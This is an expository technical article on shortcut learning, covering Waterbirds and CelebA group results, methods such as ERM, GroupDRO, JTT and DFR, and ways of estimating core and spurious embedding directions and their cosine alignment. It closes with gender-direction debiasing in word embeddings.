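# Core and spurious directions in learned embeddings: cosine alignment as a measure of shortcut reliance and as a training penalty

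## Shortcuts, groups and embeddings

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to base its predictions on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not define it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) gives the example of networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens in the scans, which differ between hospitals. The token is a spurious attribute, which correlates with the class in the training data but is not part of its definition. The visible signs of disease are the core feature, which defines the class and stays predictive when the data change.

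A neural network turns an input into a vector of numbers before classifying it. Core features and spurious attributes both affect that vector, and each is often represented as a direction in the vector space. Several research groups have used the angle between two such directions to estimate how much a model depends on a shortcut, and some have trained networks to change the angle.

Ordinary training encourages shortcuts. Its standard form, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to minimise its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, over the training examples. This average does not distinguish a correct answer based on the lung from one based on the token. Ye and colleagues explain that ERM will favour the spurious attribute when it correlates strongly with the class and is easier to learn. They link this to simplicity bias, the tendency of deep networks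 to learn simple patterns, such as a background, over intricate ones, such as the shape of an object, even if both predict the class equally well.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets recur throughout this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, so the background is the spurious attribute.

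The second dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities. Sagawa and colleagues use it for the task of predicting whether a person has blond hair, with the person's sex as the spurious attribute. Nobody engineered the correlation between hair color and sex. About 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, while those without blond hair are split almost evenly between women and men.

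Two classes and two attribute values give four groups in each dataset. The table below shows the group sizes listed in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) and the test accuracy of ERM models measured in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
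| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 96.3% |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44% | 95.1% |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41% | 99.3% |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 14% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 1% | 47.2% |

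The same two models have average accuracies of 97.3% and 95.6%, even though the CelebA model misclassifies more than half of all blond men. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training data, so a model that misclassified every one of them would lose less than one point of average accuracy. On Waterbirds, a classifier that recognised backgrounds perfectly and ignored the bird would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on every image in the two rare groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

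Average and worst-group accuracies both need some care when compared across papers. The Waterbirds test set spreads each type of bird evenly over the two backgrounds, so Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each of the four groups by its share of the training data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, average over the test images without reweighting. They report an average of 91.2% for an ERM model whose worst-group accuracy, 72.9%, is close to that of Liu and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy also depends on tuning and on when training stops. For ERM on Waterbirds with the same network design, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0%, Izmailov and colleagues 68.8% and Liu and colleagues 72.6%. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore meaningful only within a single paper.

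The 60.0% comes from a model that classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain how perfect training accuracy and the 60.0% can occur together. They treat the core and spurious features as two axes. A model with enough capacity to fit every training point can separate most of the data along the spurious axis and memorise the few exceptions, which takes less memorising than using a noisy core feature.

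They tested the idea on 3,000 simulated examples. Nine in ten belonged to the majority groups, and the noise variance of the core feature was a hundred times that of the spurious one. The largest models had a worst-group test error of around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model, even though the training loss gave the rare groups extra weight. When they replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, larger models no longer did worse.

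### Embeddings and directions

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The backbone, which holds nearly all the layers, turns an image x into a vector z, its embedding. The head, usually a single linear layer, turns z into a prediction. In ResNet-50, the image network behind most of the results on these two datasets, z contains 2,048 numbers. With two classes the head can be written as

score = w · z + b,

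where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. The image affects the score only through the inner product of z with w. If two embeddings differ only at right angles to w, they get the same score, however different the images look. The head thus singles out one direction in the space of embeddings.

An attribute can have a direction too. If images with water backgrounds have, on average, different embeddings from images with land backgrounds, the vector from one average to the other is a candidate for the background direction. (The next section covers how to estimate such directions and what can distort the estimates.) This is only useful if the attribute does vary along a line, which can be tested with a probe, a small classifier fitted to embeddings from a frozen backbone. Izmailov and colleagues fitted linear probes for the background to backbones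 trained on Waterbirds and reached a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. A linear probe's prediction depends on the embedding only through its inner product with one vector, so this accuracy means that at least one direction mostly separates land from water.

That direction may not separate cleanly from the rest of the embedding. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) found that linear classifiers could predict both bird type and background well from the embeddings of three networks never trained on Waterbirds. They then tried to remove the background information by deleting all but the coordinates that responded most strongly to bird pixels relative to background pixels.

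With ResNet-50 this raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier from 60.2% to 67.7%, but with DINOv2, a newer network, it lowered accuracy. Darbinyan and colleagues did better with a linear remapping, trained on group-balanced data to separate the embedding into a bird part, a background part and a remainder. A classifier using only the bird part reached 78.7%. They estimated that the best linear classifier on the original embedding would reach 82.9%. The result comes from one dataset, but it supports analysing directions rather than single coordinates. It also suggests that the bird and background directions overlap, so the angle between them is worth measuring.

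### Four training methods

ERM, described above, uses no information about groups and serves as the starting point for every comparison.

Sagawa and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) in 2019. It minimises the average loss of the worst group by keeping a weight for each group and raising the weights of groups with high loss during training. It requires a group label for every training image and a limit on how closely the network fits the data. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, no better than ERM's, until a stronger penalty on large parameters raised it to 86.7%.

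Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, trains an ERM model briefly, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeat those examples many times. JTT uses no group labels in training but depends on them for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

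*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR takes a network trained with ERM, keeps the backbone unchanged, and replaces the head with a new linear one fitted to held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The smallest of the four groups in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced sample holds only 532. Kirichenko and colleagues average the heads from ten such samples.

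Their comparison of the four methods runs as follows.

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds, worst group (average) | CelebA, worst group (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | nowhere | 74.9% (98.1%) | 46.9% (95.3%) |
| JTT | validation, for tuning | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| DFR | validation, for tuning and to fit the head | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |

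### Encoding and reliance

DFR (last row of the table) leaves the backbone unchanged, yet it recovers 18 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. The information needed to classify the rare groups must already have been in the embedding, and the ERM head was using it poorly.

A network encodes an attribute if one can read the attribute from the embedding, and relies on it if changing the attribute would change the output. Kirichenko and colleagues tested reliance almost directly by replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for an ERM model, and from 38.4% to 94% for a model trained without any rare-group images. Both models therefore encoded the bird well but relied on the background whenever one was present.

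GroupDRO also works mostly by changing the head. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues found worst-group accuracies of 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for GroupDRO. When they fitted new heads to both backbones with DFR, the accuracies became 91.1% for the ERM backbone and 90% for the GroupDRO backbone. If GroupDRO had produced a better encoding of the bird, its backbone should have kept an advantage.

It is less certain how far this generalises. Waterbirds is an easy test because the networks start from a backbone already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% when they applied DFR to such a backbone without first training it on Waterbirds, against 92.9% after training, so much of what DFR recovers there was present from the start. On CelebA, training on the dataset improved the DFR result for every network they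 tried.

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran experiments without pretraining, on synthetic images with an easy spurious picture stacked on top of a harder core one. They could usually decode the core feature from the embedding, except in the hardest case, where a handwritten digit predicted the class perfectly and the core feature was the difference between a car and a truck.

A new head does not always end the reliance on a shortcut either. Le and colleagues applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only beside benign ones. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. They found individual coordinates of the embedding that responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present, and the new head still used some of these. They acknowledge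 that the heat maps behind this observation may be inaccurate. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that a new head improves on ERM mainly when its data are better balanced than the original training set.

The main difficulty in measuring shortcuts with directions is that a network can encode a feature without relying on it. A long vector between the average water embedding and the average land embedding shows that the network encodes the background, but not whether the head uses it. Cosine alignment compares this background direction with a second direction, such as the one that separates the classes or the head's own weight vector w. It is the inner product of the two directions divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high cosine between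 w and the background direction suggests reliance, but it is good evidence only if the cosine rises and falls with the model's errors on the rare groups.

When the cosine is part of the training loss, training can lower it by making the output depend less on the background. Training can also lower it by rearranging the embedding so that the measured direction no longer captures the background, while the errors on waterbirds over land stay the same.

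## How core and spurious directions are estimated, with a worked example

The cosine between the core and spurious directions is only as informative as the estimates of those directions. Researchers have to estimate them from a limited number of embeddings, in data where class and attribute are strongly correlated, and there are several reasonable ways to do so. On the same embeddings, the four methods below give cosines ranging from 0 to almost 1.

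The class y and the attribute a each take the value +1 or −1. In Waterbirds, y = +1 could stand for a waterbird and a = +1 for a water background.

The simplest estimate, the pooled direction, is the mean embedding of all examples with a = +1 minus the mean embedding of all examples with a = −1, regardless of class. It has the same direction as Cov(z, a), the vector of covariances between each coordinate of the embedding z and a. Replacing a with y gives the pooled class direction.

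The within-class direction is the average of the same difference computed separately in each class. For the background, one computes the difference between waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land, does the same for landbirds, and averages the two. The matching class direction comes from comparing waterbirds with landbirds over the same background.

A regression handles both labels at once. It fits every coordinate of the embedding as a linear function of class and attribute,

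z ≈ m + y·u + a·v,

where m is a constant vector, u is the class direction and v is the attribute direction. Like the within-class direction, v describes how the embedding changes with the attribute when the class stays fixed.

The fourth estimate is the weight vector of a probe, which predicts the label from the embedding instead of the embedding from the label. A least-squares probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Cov(z, a), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. This differs from the pooled direction only by the factor Σ⁻¹, but that factor can change the result a great deal.

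### A two-dimensional embedding

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates. The two classes are equally common, as are the two attribute values, and the correlation between y and a is 0.9, so they agree in 95% of examples. The mean embedding of each group is (y, a), so the first coordinate encodes the class and the second encodes the attribute. Each coordinate also has independent Gaussian noise, with variance 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The attribute is therefore easier to predict from the embedding than the class, as shortcuts often are.

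Among the examples with a = +1, 95% have y = +1 and 5% have y = −1, so the first coordinate averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Their mean embedding is (0.9, 1), and the mean for a = −1 is (−0.9, −1). The pooled attribute direction is therefore (0.9, 1), and by the same reasoning the pooled class direction is (1, 0.9). Their cosine is 1.8/1.81, or 0.99. But within a class, changing the attribute moves the mean only along the second coordinate.

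The table lists all four estimates, with lengths simplified. The last column shows the cosine when the embedding no longer encodes the attribute, so the group means are (y, 0).

| Estimate | Class direction | Attribute direction | Cosine | Cosine without the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | (1, 0.9) | (0.9, 1) | 0.99 | 1 |
| Within-class | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | undefined |
| Regression | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | undefined |
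| Least-squares probe | (1, 2.05) | (0.19, 1) | 0.96 | 1 |

Removing the attribute raises the pooled cosine to exactly 1. The two pooled directions become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), which are parallel because the a = +1 and a = −1 groups now differ only in their class proportions. The within-class attribute direction becomes zero, so its cosine with any other direction is undefined.

Probe accuracy has the same problem. With the attribute gone, a probe for a can still be right 81% of the time by using the sign of the first coordinate. High probe accuracy on data with this correlation is therefore weak evidence that a network encodes the attribute.

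### Class composition in the pooled direction

The example is an instance of a general identity. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, write the mean embedding for an attribute value as a mixture of group means:

μ(a) = Σ_c P(y = c | a) · μ(c, a),

where the sum runs over the classes c. The weights P(y = c | a) differ between the two attribute values whenever class and attribute are correlated. The two mixtures then differ even if the attribute has no effect on the mean embedding of any class.

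This effect can be large. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with a water background and 1.6% of those with a land background. If the mean difference between the two kinds of bird is the same on both backgrounds, the pooled background direction equals the true background difference plus 84% of the bird difference.

For balanced labels with correlation ρ and additive group means, the pooled attribute direction is v + ρu and the pooled class direction is u + ρv. If u and v are orthogonal and v is r times as long as u, a little algebra gives

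cos² = ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ²)² · r²/(1 + r²)²).

The term r²/(1 + r²)² is largest at r = 1, so the pooled cosine is lowest when the embedding represents class and attribute equally strongly. It rises toward 1 as the attribute becomes stronger or weaker than that. With a correlation of only 0.5, the pooled cosine is 0.80 at r = 1 and 0.99 at r = 0.1. Training that successfully suppresses an attribute can therefore increase the pooled cosine. Deng and colleagues warn of this problem with their own measure, which for two classes is the squared cosine between the class and attribute centroids.

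The pooled direction does have a statistical advantage, because the within-class direction on Waterbirds depends on the mean of just 56 images of waterbirds over land. If embeddings scatter equally widely in every group, the within-class direction has 5.6 times the sampling variance of the pooled one. The regression reduces this factor to 4.0 by giving more weight to the class with more usable data, with 77% on landbirds and 23% on waterbirds. Because of this weighting, the regression and the plain average are both valid but will differ when the background shifts the two kinds of bird differently.

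A more complete solution is to estimate the direction on data in which class and attribute are independent. In such data ρ is zero, so the pooled direction equals the within-class direction if the group means are additive. The data can be a small set of images collected for this purpose, so the training data don't need to change.

The within-class average can also miss an attribute that the embedding encodes clearly. If the attribute moved one class by (0, 2) and the other by (0, −2), the average would be zero. Deng and colleagues avoid this cancellation by averaging squared lengths. All these estimates except the probe also use only means. As Deng and colleagues point out, two groups can have equal means and still differ in ways that another classifier could detect.

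### What the head does with the embedding

So far the example has no classifier. The linear head with the smallest squared error has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Cov(z, y). Including the variation between groups, the variances of the two coordinates are 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and their covariance is 0.9. The covariance vector with the class is (1, 0.9). Multiplying it by the inverse of Σ gives

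w ∝ (1.25 · 1 − 0.9 · 0.9, −0.9 · 1 + 2 · 0.9) = (0.44, 0.9),

or about (1, 2.05). This head gives the attribute coordinate twice the weight of the class coordinate, because the attribute coordinate is less noisy and almost always agrees with the class.

For an example with y = +1 and a = +1, the score averages 1 + 2.05 = 3.05 with a standard deviation of 1.43, so it falls below zero about 1.7% of the time. If a = −1 instead, the score averages 1 − 2.05 = −1.05, and the head is wrong 77% of the time. The overall error is only 5.4% because the minority groups make up 5% of the data.

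If we fit the head to data with equal numbers from all four groups, as deep feature reweighting does, the correlation vanishes, and the covariance vector and the head both become (1, 0). The new head has a 16% error in every group, which is three times the first head's overall error on the original data and about a fifth of its worst-group error.

Both heads use the same embedding, so the pooled cosine is 0.99 and the within-class cosine is 0 for both. But the worst-group error is 77% for one head and 16% for the other. No cosine between two embedding directions can distinguish the heads, because it does not depend on the head.

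Comparing the head's own weights with an attribute direction works better, provided that the direction is a good estimate.

| Attribute direction | Cosine with head (1, 2.05) | Cosine with head (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class (0, 1) | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pooled (0.9, 1) | 0.96 | 0.67 |

The head that ignores the attribute has a cosine of zero with the within-class direction and 0.67 with the pooled direction. The pooled value makes the head appear to depend heavily on the attribute, but it comes entirely from class composition.

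### Filters and patterns

Probe weights can mislead even when class and attribute are independent. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers had been interpreting large classifier weights as a sign that a sensor picks up the activity of interest.

In their simplest case, one channel records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, with weights of (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size even though the second channel contains none of the signal. In another of their examples, the two classes differ only in the first channel, yet the optimal classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The first channel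 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the second has 0.04, and the weighted combination has 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter and the vector of changes in the data a pattern. A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel other variation in the same channels, and you can't tell from a single weight which of the two it is for.

The same thing happens in a two-dimensional embedding. Suppose the attribute moves the embedding by ±(0, 1), independently of the class, and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two coordinates. The pattern is (0, 1). The inverse of the noise covariance is proportional to the matrix with rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), so the probe points along (−0.8, 1), 39 degrees from the pattern. The first coordinate contains no information about the attribute on its own, but it shares most of the second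 coordinate's noise, so subtracting 0.8 times the first coordinate from the second reduces that noise. Reading the attribute along the pattern gives an error of 16%, compared with 4.8% along the probe's direction.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover a pattern from a filter. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Σw, the covariance between the data and the filter's output. In the example, multiplying (−0.8, 1) by the noise covariance gives (0, 0.36), which is again the right direction. For a probe fitted by least squares, this is the same as computing Cov(z, a), so the pattern is the difference of means, which can be computed without training a probe.

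A linear head's score depends on the embedding z only through w · z, so the head is insensitive to an attribute with pattern v exactly when w · v = 0. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to prefer the pattern over the filter for measuring and limiting reliance. A head orthogonal to the filter can still rely on the attribute. For example, the head (1, 0.8) is orthogonal to the filter (−0.8, 1), but its dot product with the pattern (0, 1) is 0.8. The head (1, 0) does not respond to the attribute, yet its cosine with the filter is −0.62.

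Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the distinction on image networks. They studied concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal representation that stand for human-understandable concepts and usually come from probe weights. To find the true direction, they made pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp printed on a photograph of a skin lesion, and took the difference between the two representations. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three of their controlled datasets, the difference of means had a higher cosine with the true direction than the probe did. The probe was better at detecting the concept, as expected of a filter.

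They also constructed a case in which the error leads to a wrong conclusion about reliance. A linear model with weights (1, −1) is insensitive to a concept that moves the data along (1, 1). When they measured the model's sensitivity to the concept with a probe direction, the result changed with the angle of an unrelated noise source. When they used the difference of means instead, the result was zero at every angle.

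Their results for correcting shortcuts were less uniform. They fine-tuned networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the estimated direction, then tested them on images that all contained the artifact. For a ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions with inserted timestamps, accuracy on these images was 54% before correction, at most 60% with any probe direction, and 73% with the difference of means. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. For the same type of network on hand X-rays, where the artifact was a change in brightness, accuracy on images with the artifact was 74% with the best probe direction and 67% with the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may correlate with the artifact direction in that case.

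This would fit the mathematics of class composition. Their proof that the difference of means resists noise assumes that the noise is independent of the concept label. A class that correlates with the concept violates this assumption, so the difference of means includes part of the class direction, as in the pooled estimate above. Switching from filter to pattern corrects for correlated noise but not for class composition. Fel and colleagues avoid the class composition problem by assuming that the attribute varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate the direction.

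Filter and pattern are also two points on a longer scale. Fel and colleagues consider the unit direction that maximises

R² · V^γ,

where R² is the squared correlation between the attribute and the embedding's coordinate along the direction, V is the variance of that coordinate, and γ sets the importance of variance. At γ = 0 the solution is the least-squares probe, at γ = 1 it is the difference of means, and as γ grows it approaches the direction of greatest overall variance.

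They tried a range of these directions on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always agreed during training, penalising the head for using each direction in turn. At the probe end of the range, worst-group accuracy was about 61% for a linear head and 63% for a nonlinear one. As γ increased, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then declined. Many directions worked about as well as the difference of means, so estimating the pattern exactly may matter less than staying away from the pure filter.

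### The choice of inner product

Even with perfect estimates, a cosine depends on how each coordinate of the embedding is scaled. The directions (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) have a cosine of 0.20. Multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by ten changes them to (10, 0.1) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. Dividing the head's first weight by ten at the same time keeps every prediction the same.

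Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, states the general rule. One can multiply the embedding by any invertible matrix D and compensate by multiplying the head's weights by the inverse, and the network computes the same function. The cosine between two embedding directions u and v then becomes

uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv), with G = DᵀD.

The cosine stays the same for every pair of directions only if D is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling.

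Cain measured the effect by inserting such matrices into trained networks. The cosine between the representations of two images changed by an average of 0.13 in a small network for handwritten digits and 0.05 in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The predicted classes did not change. These cosines compare individual images, so they are only a rough guide to how much the cosine between class and attribute directions would change.

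This freedom is a practical problem if training leaves the scale undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied recommendation models that predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of two learned vectors, in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* Under one common training objective, each coordinate of the item vectors can be stretched by any factor if the same coordinate of the user vectors shrinks to match. In one special case, they found factors that make every pair of different items exactly orthogonal without changing any predictions.

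A second objective, which penalises the size of the two sets of vectors separately, has a unique solution apart from rotations. The penalty resembles weight decay, which is standard in network training, so the scale of a real network's embedding is probably less arbitrary than the algebra allows. Steck and colleagues caution that a unique cosine may not be meaningful. They also expect the problem to be at least as bad in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties.

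*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from applying cosine similarity to embeddings whose angles were never constrained in training. If training forces all embeddings to have length 1, the freedom to rescale disappears. The usual Waterbirds and CelebA classifiers have no such constraint on the last layer. Adding one would not remove the class-composition effect, because that effect comes from averaging over unequal mixtures of groups.

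Patterns and filters respond to rescaling in opposite ways. Pahde and colleagues prove that if one coordinate of the embedding grows by a factor γ, the corresponding entry of the difference of means grows by γ, while that of an unregularised logistic probe shrinks by γ. A head behaves like a filter here. Its inner product with a pattern therefore does not change:

(D⁻ᵀw) · (Dv) = w · v.

The cosine changes with the coordinates because it divides this fixed dot product by two lengths that depend on them. In the first worked example, w · v is 2.05 for the attribute and w · u is 1 for the class, so changing the background moves the score about twice as far as changing the bird. That ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates or the length of w.

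### Whitening and its cost

Another solution is to fix the coordinates by a rule. Whitening, which Cain describes as a canonical choice of coordinates, multiplies the embedding by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the embedding's covariance. Every coordinate then has variance 1, and no two are correlated. The inner product of two embedding directions u and v in the whitened space is uᵀΣ⁻¹v. If the embedding is multiplied by D, the directions become Du and Dv and the covariance becomes DΣDᵀ. The D's cancel, so the whitened cosine stays the same.

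For head weights, the matrix to use is Σ instead of Σ⁻¹. The quantity √(wᵀΣw), called the Σ-norm of w, equals the standard deviation of the head's score and is also unaffected by D. Applying the same formula to a difference of means gives a value that depends on D, because the factors of D compound instead of cancelling. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses the Σ-norm in a training loss that penalises a classifier's alignment with the spurious direction.

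Whitening does not correct for class composition. In the worked example, the pooled cosine is 0.99 before whitening and 0.98 after. The choice of covariance also matters, so a whitened cosine is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. The within-class directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) remain orthogonal after whitening with the noise covariance inside the groups, but their cosine becomes −0.57 after whitening with the covariance of all the data. This total covariance includes the correlation between class and attribute, which whitening removes by compressing the embedding along the line where the two agree.

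The other difficulty is that there is too little data to estimate the covariance matrix well. For the 2,048 coordinates of a ResNet-50 embedding, the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images. If the true covariance were the identity, whitening should change nothing. But with this many Gaussian samples, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that the eigenvalues of the estimated matrix will range from about 0.12 to 2.7. Whitening with that estimate would stretch some directions by a factor of up to 2.9 and shrink others by up to 1.7 because of sampling noise alone. With the 532 images of a group-balanced validation sample, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

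Standardising each coordinate separately takes much less computation, since it requires only 2,048 variances. It would undo the tenfold rescaling above, but not a transformation that mixes coordinates. Pahde and colleagues found in their experiments that rescaling the features brought probe directions closer to the true concept direction, but the difference of means was still closer.

When a covariance matrix is hard to invert, people usually add a small multiple of the identity, τI, before inverting it. This makes the result partly dependent on scale again, because rescaling the coordinates changes the covariance matrix but not τI. It can also create reliance on a spurious feature where there was none, as *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows for ridge regression, which adds the same term.

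They assume that the label depends only on the core features, plus noise, and that the model observes those features exactly. Ordinary regression then gives the spurious features no weight on average, provided there are at least as many samples as coordinates. (In the worked example the head observes only a noisy version of the class, so the attribute is useful to it even without a ridge term.) Their measure of spurious learning is the covariance between the true label and the model's output after an unrelated core feature has replaced the original one. For a single core and a single spurious feature, both ±1 with correlation α, their formula reduces to

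α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²).

The measure is zero at τ = 0 and, for small τ, grows in proportion to α²/(1 − α²), where 1 − α² is the share of the spurious feature's variance that the core feature does not explain. With τ = 0.1, the measure is 0.03 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.20 at a correlation of 0.9. Tuning the ridge term on ordinary test data does not eliminate spurious learning, because Bombari and Mondelli prove that the value with the lowest test loss lies in a range where spurious learning is positive and still increasing.

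## The gender direction in word embeddings, 2016 to 2019

The first well-known use of an attribute direction as both a diagnostic and a penalty was for gender in word embeddings. A word embedding assigns each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Words with related meanings get similar vectors, and some relations between words appear as differences between their vectors. For example, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen".

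Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that the vector difference "man" minus "woman" is close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They worked mainly with word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word, and scaled every vector to length 1. Gender is a spurious attribute of a word like "nurse", because the word's definition does not mention it. Examining the vectors alone can show that they encode gender, but not whether a system that later uses them relies on it.

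### A direction from word pairs

To estimate the gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues chose ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". Subtracting one word's vector from the other's cancels most of their shared meaning, much as the within-class direction holds the class fixed. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because some words have other uses ("to man the station"), so they used the first principal component of the differences. This is the unit vector g whose squared inner products with the ten differences have the largest sum.

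They then measured the bias of a set N of gender-neutral words by its average alignment with g:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) · Σ |cos(w, g)|^c,

where the sum runs over the words w in N and c sets how strictly to count small alignments. With c = 1, the value for 327 occupations was 0.08. Position on the "she" minus "he" axis also had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is, so the projection captured something people recognise.

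The correction, hard debiasing, subtracts the gender component from each neutral word and rescales the result to length 1:

w ← (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖.

Words gendered by definition, such as "mother", keep their gender component. A further step makes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" symmetric, so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally far from both.

The method makes DirectBias zero by construction, so DirectBias can't show whether the method worked. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and asked crowd workers whether each one reflected a stereotype. The share that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points.

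They also tried a softer version that already used an alignment penalty. It applies a linear map to all the vectors, chosen to minimize the change in their inner products plus a penalty on the squared inner products between neutral words and the gender direction. This version removed fewer stereotyped analogies.

### A penalty during training

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, moved the penalty into the training of the vectors. They started from GloVe, an algorithm that fits the inner products of word vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. Their variant, GN-GloVe, splits each vector into a single coordinate reserved for gender and a remainder, w_a, that should be free of it. The training loss is

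J = J_G + λ_d · J_D + λ_e · J_E.

J_G is the ordinary GloVe loss. J_D pushes the reserved coordinates of male and female words, such as "waiter" and "waitress", apart. The alignment penalty is

J_E = Σ (v_g · w_a)²,

summed over the neutral words. The direction v_g is the average difference between the w_a parts of male and female words in a list of pairs. Zhao and colleagues set both λ's to 0.8.

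To save computation, they recomputed v_g only at the start of each pass through the data and treated it as constant in between. This also prevents the optimiser from lowering J_E directly by moving the gendered pairs closer together. J_E is an inner product rather than a cosine, so shorter vectors would lower it too, although J_G limits how far they can shrink.

The penalty in GN-GloVe removed only part of the alignment. The average projection of occupations onto the "he" minus "she" direction was 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for GloVe vectors after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe preserved legitimate gender information better than hard debiasing did. In a test to find which of four word pairs was most analogous to "he" and "she", the top-scoring pair was gendered by definition 97.7% of the time with GN-GloVe and 84.1% of the time with the hard-debiased vectors.

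### The clustering and classifier tests

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) asked whether gender could still be recovered from the neutral words after either treatment. They left out words that are gendered by definition and labelled each remaining word as male- or female-biased by its projection onto "he" minus "she" in the untreated vectors.

For the clustering test, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, used k-means to sort them into two clusters without the labels, and counted how often the clusters matched the labels. For the classifier test, they took the 2,500 most biased words of each gender, trained a nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine with an RBF kernel) on 1,000 of the 5,000, and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would give about 50% in both tests.

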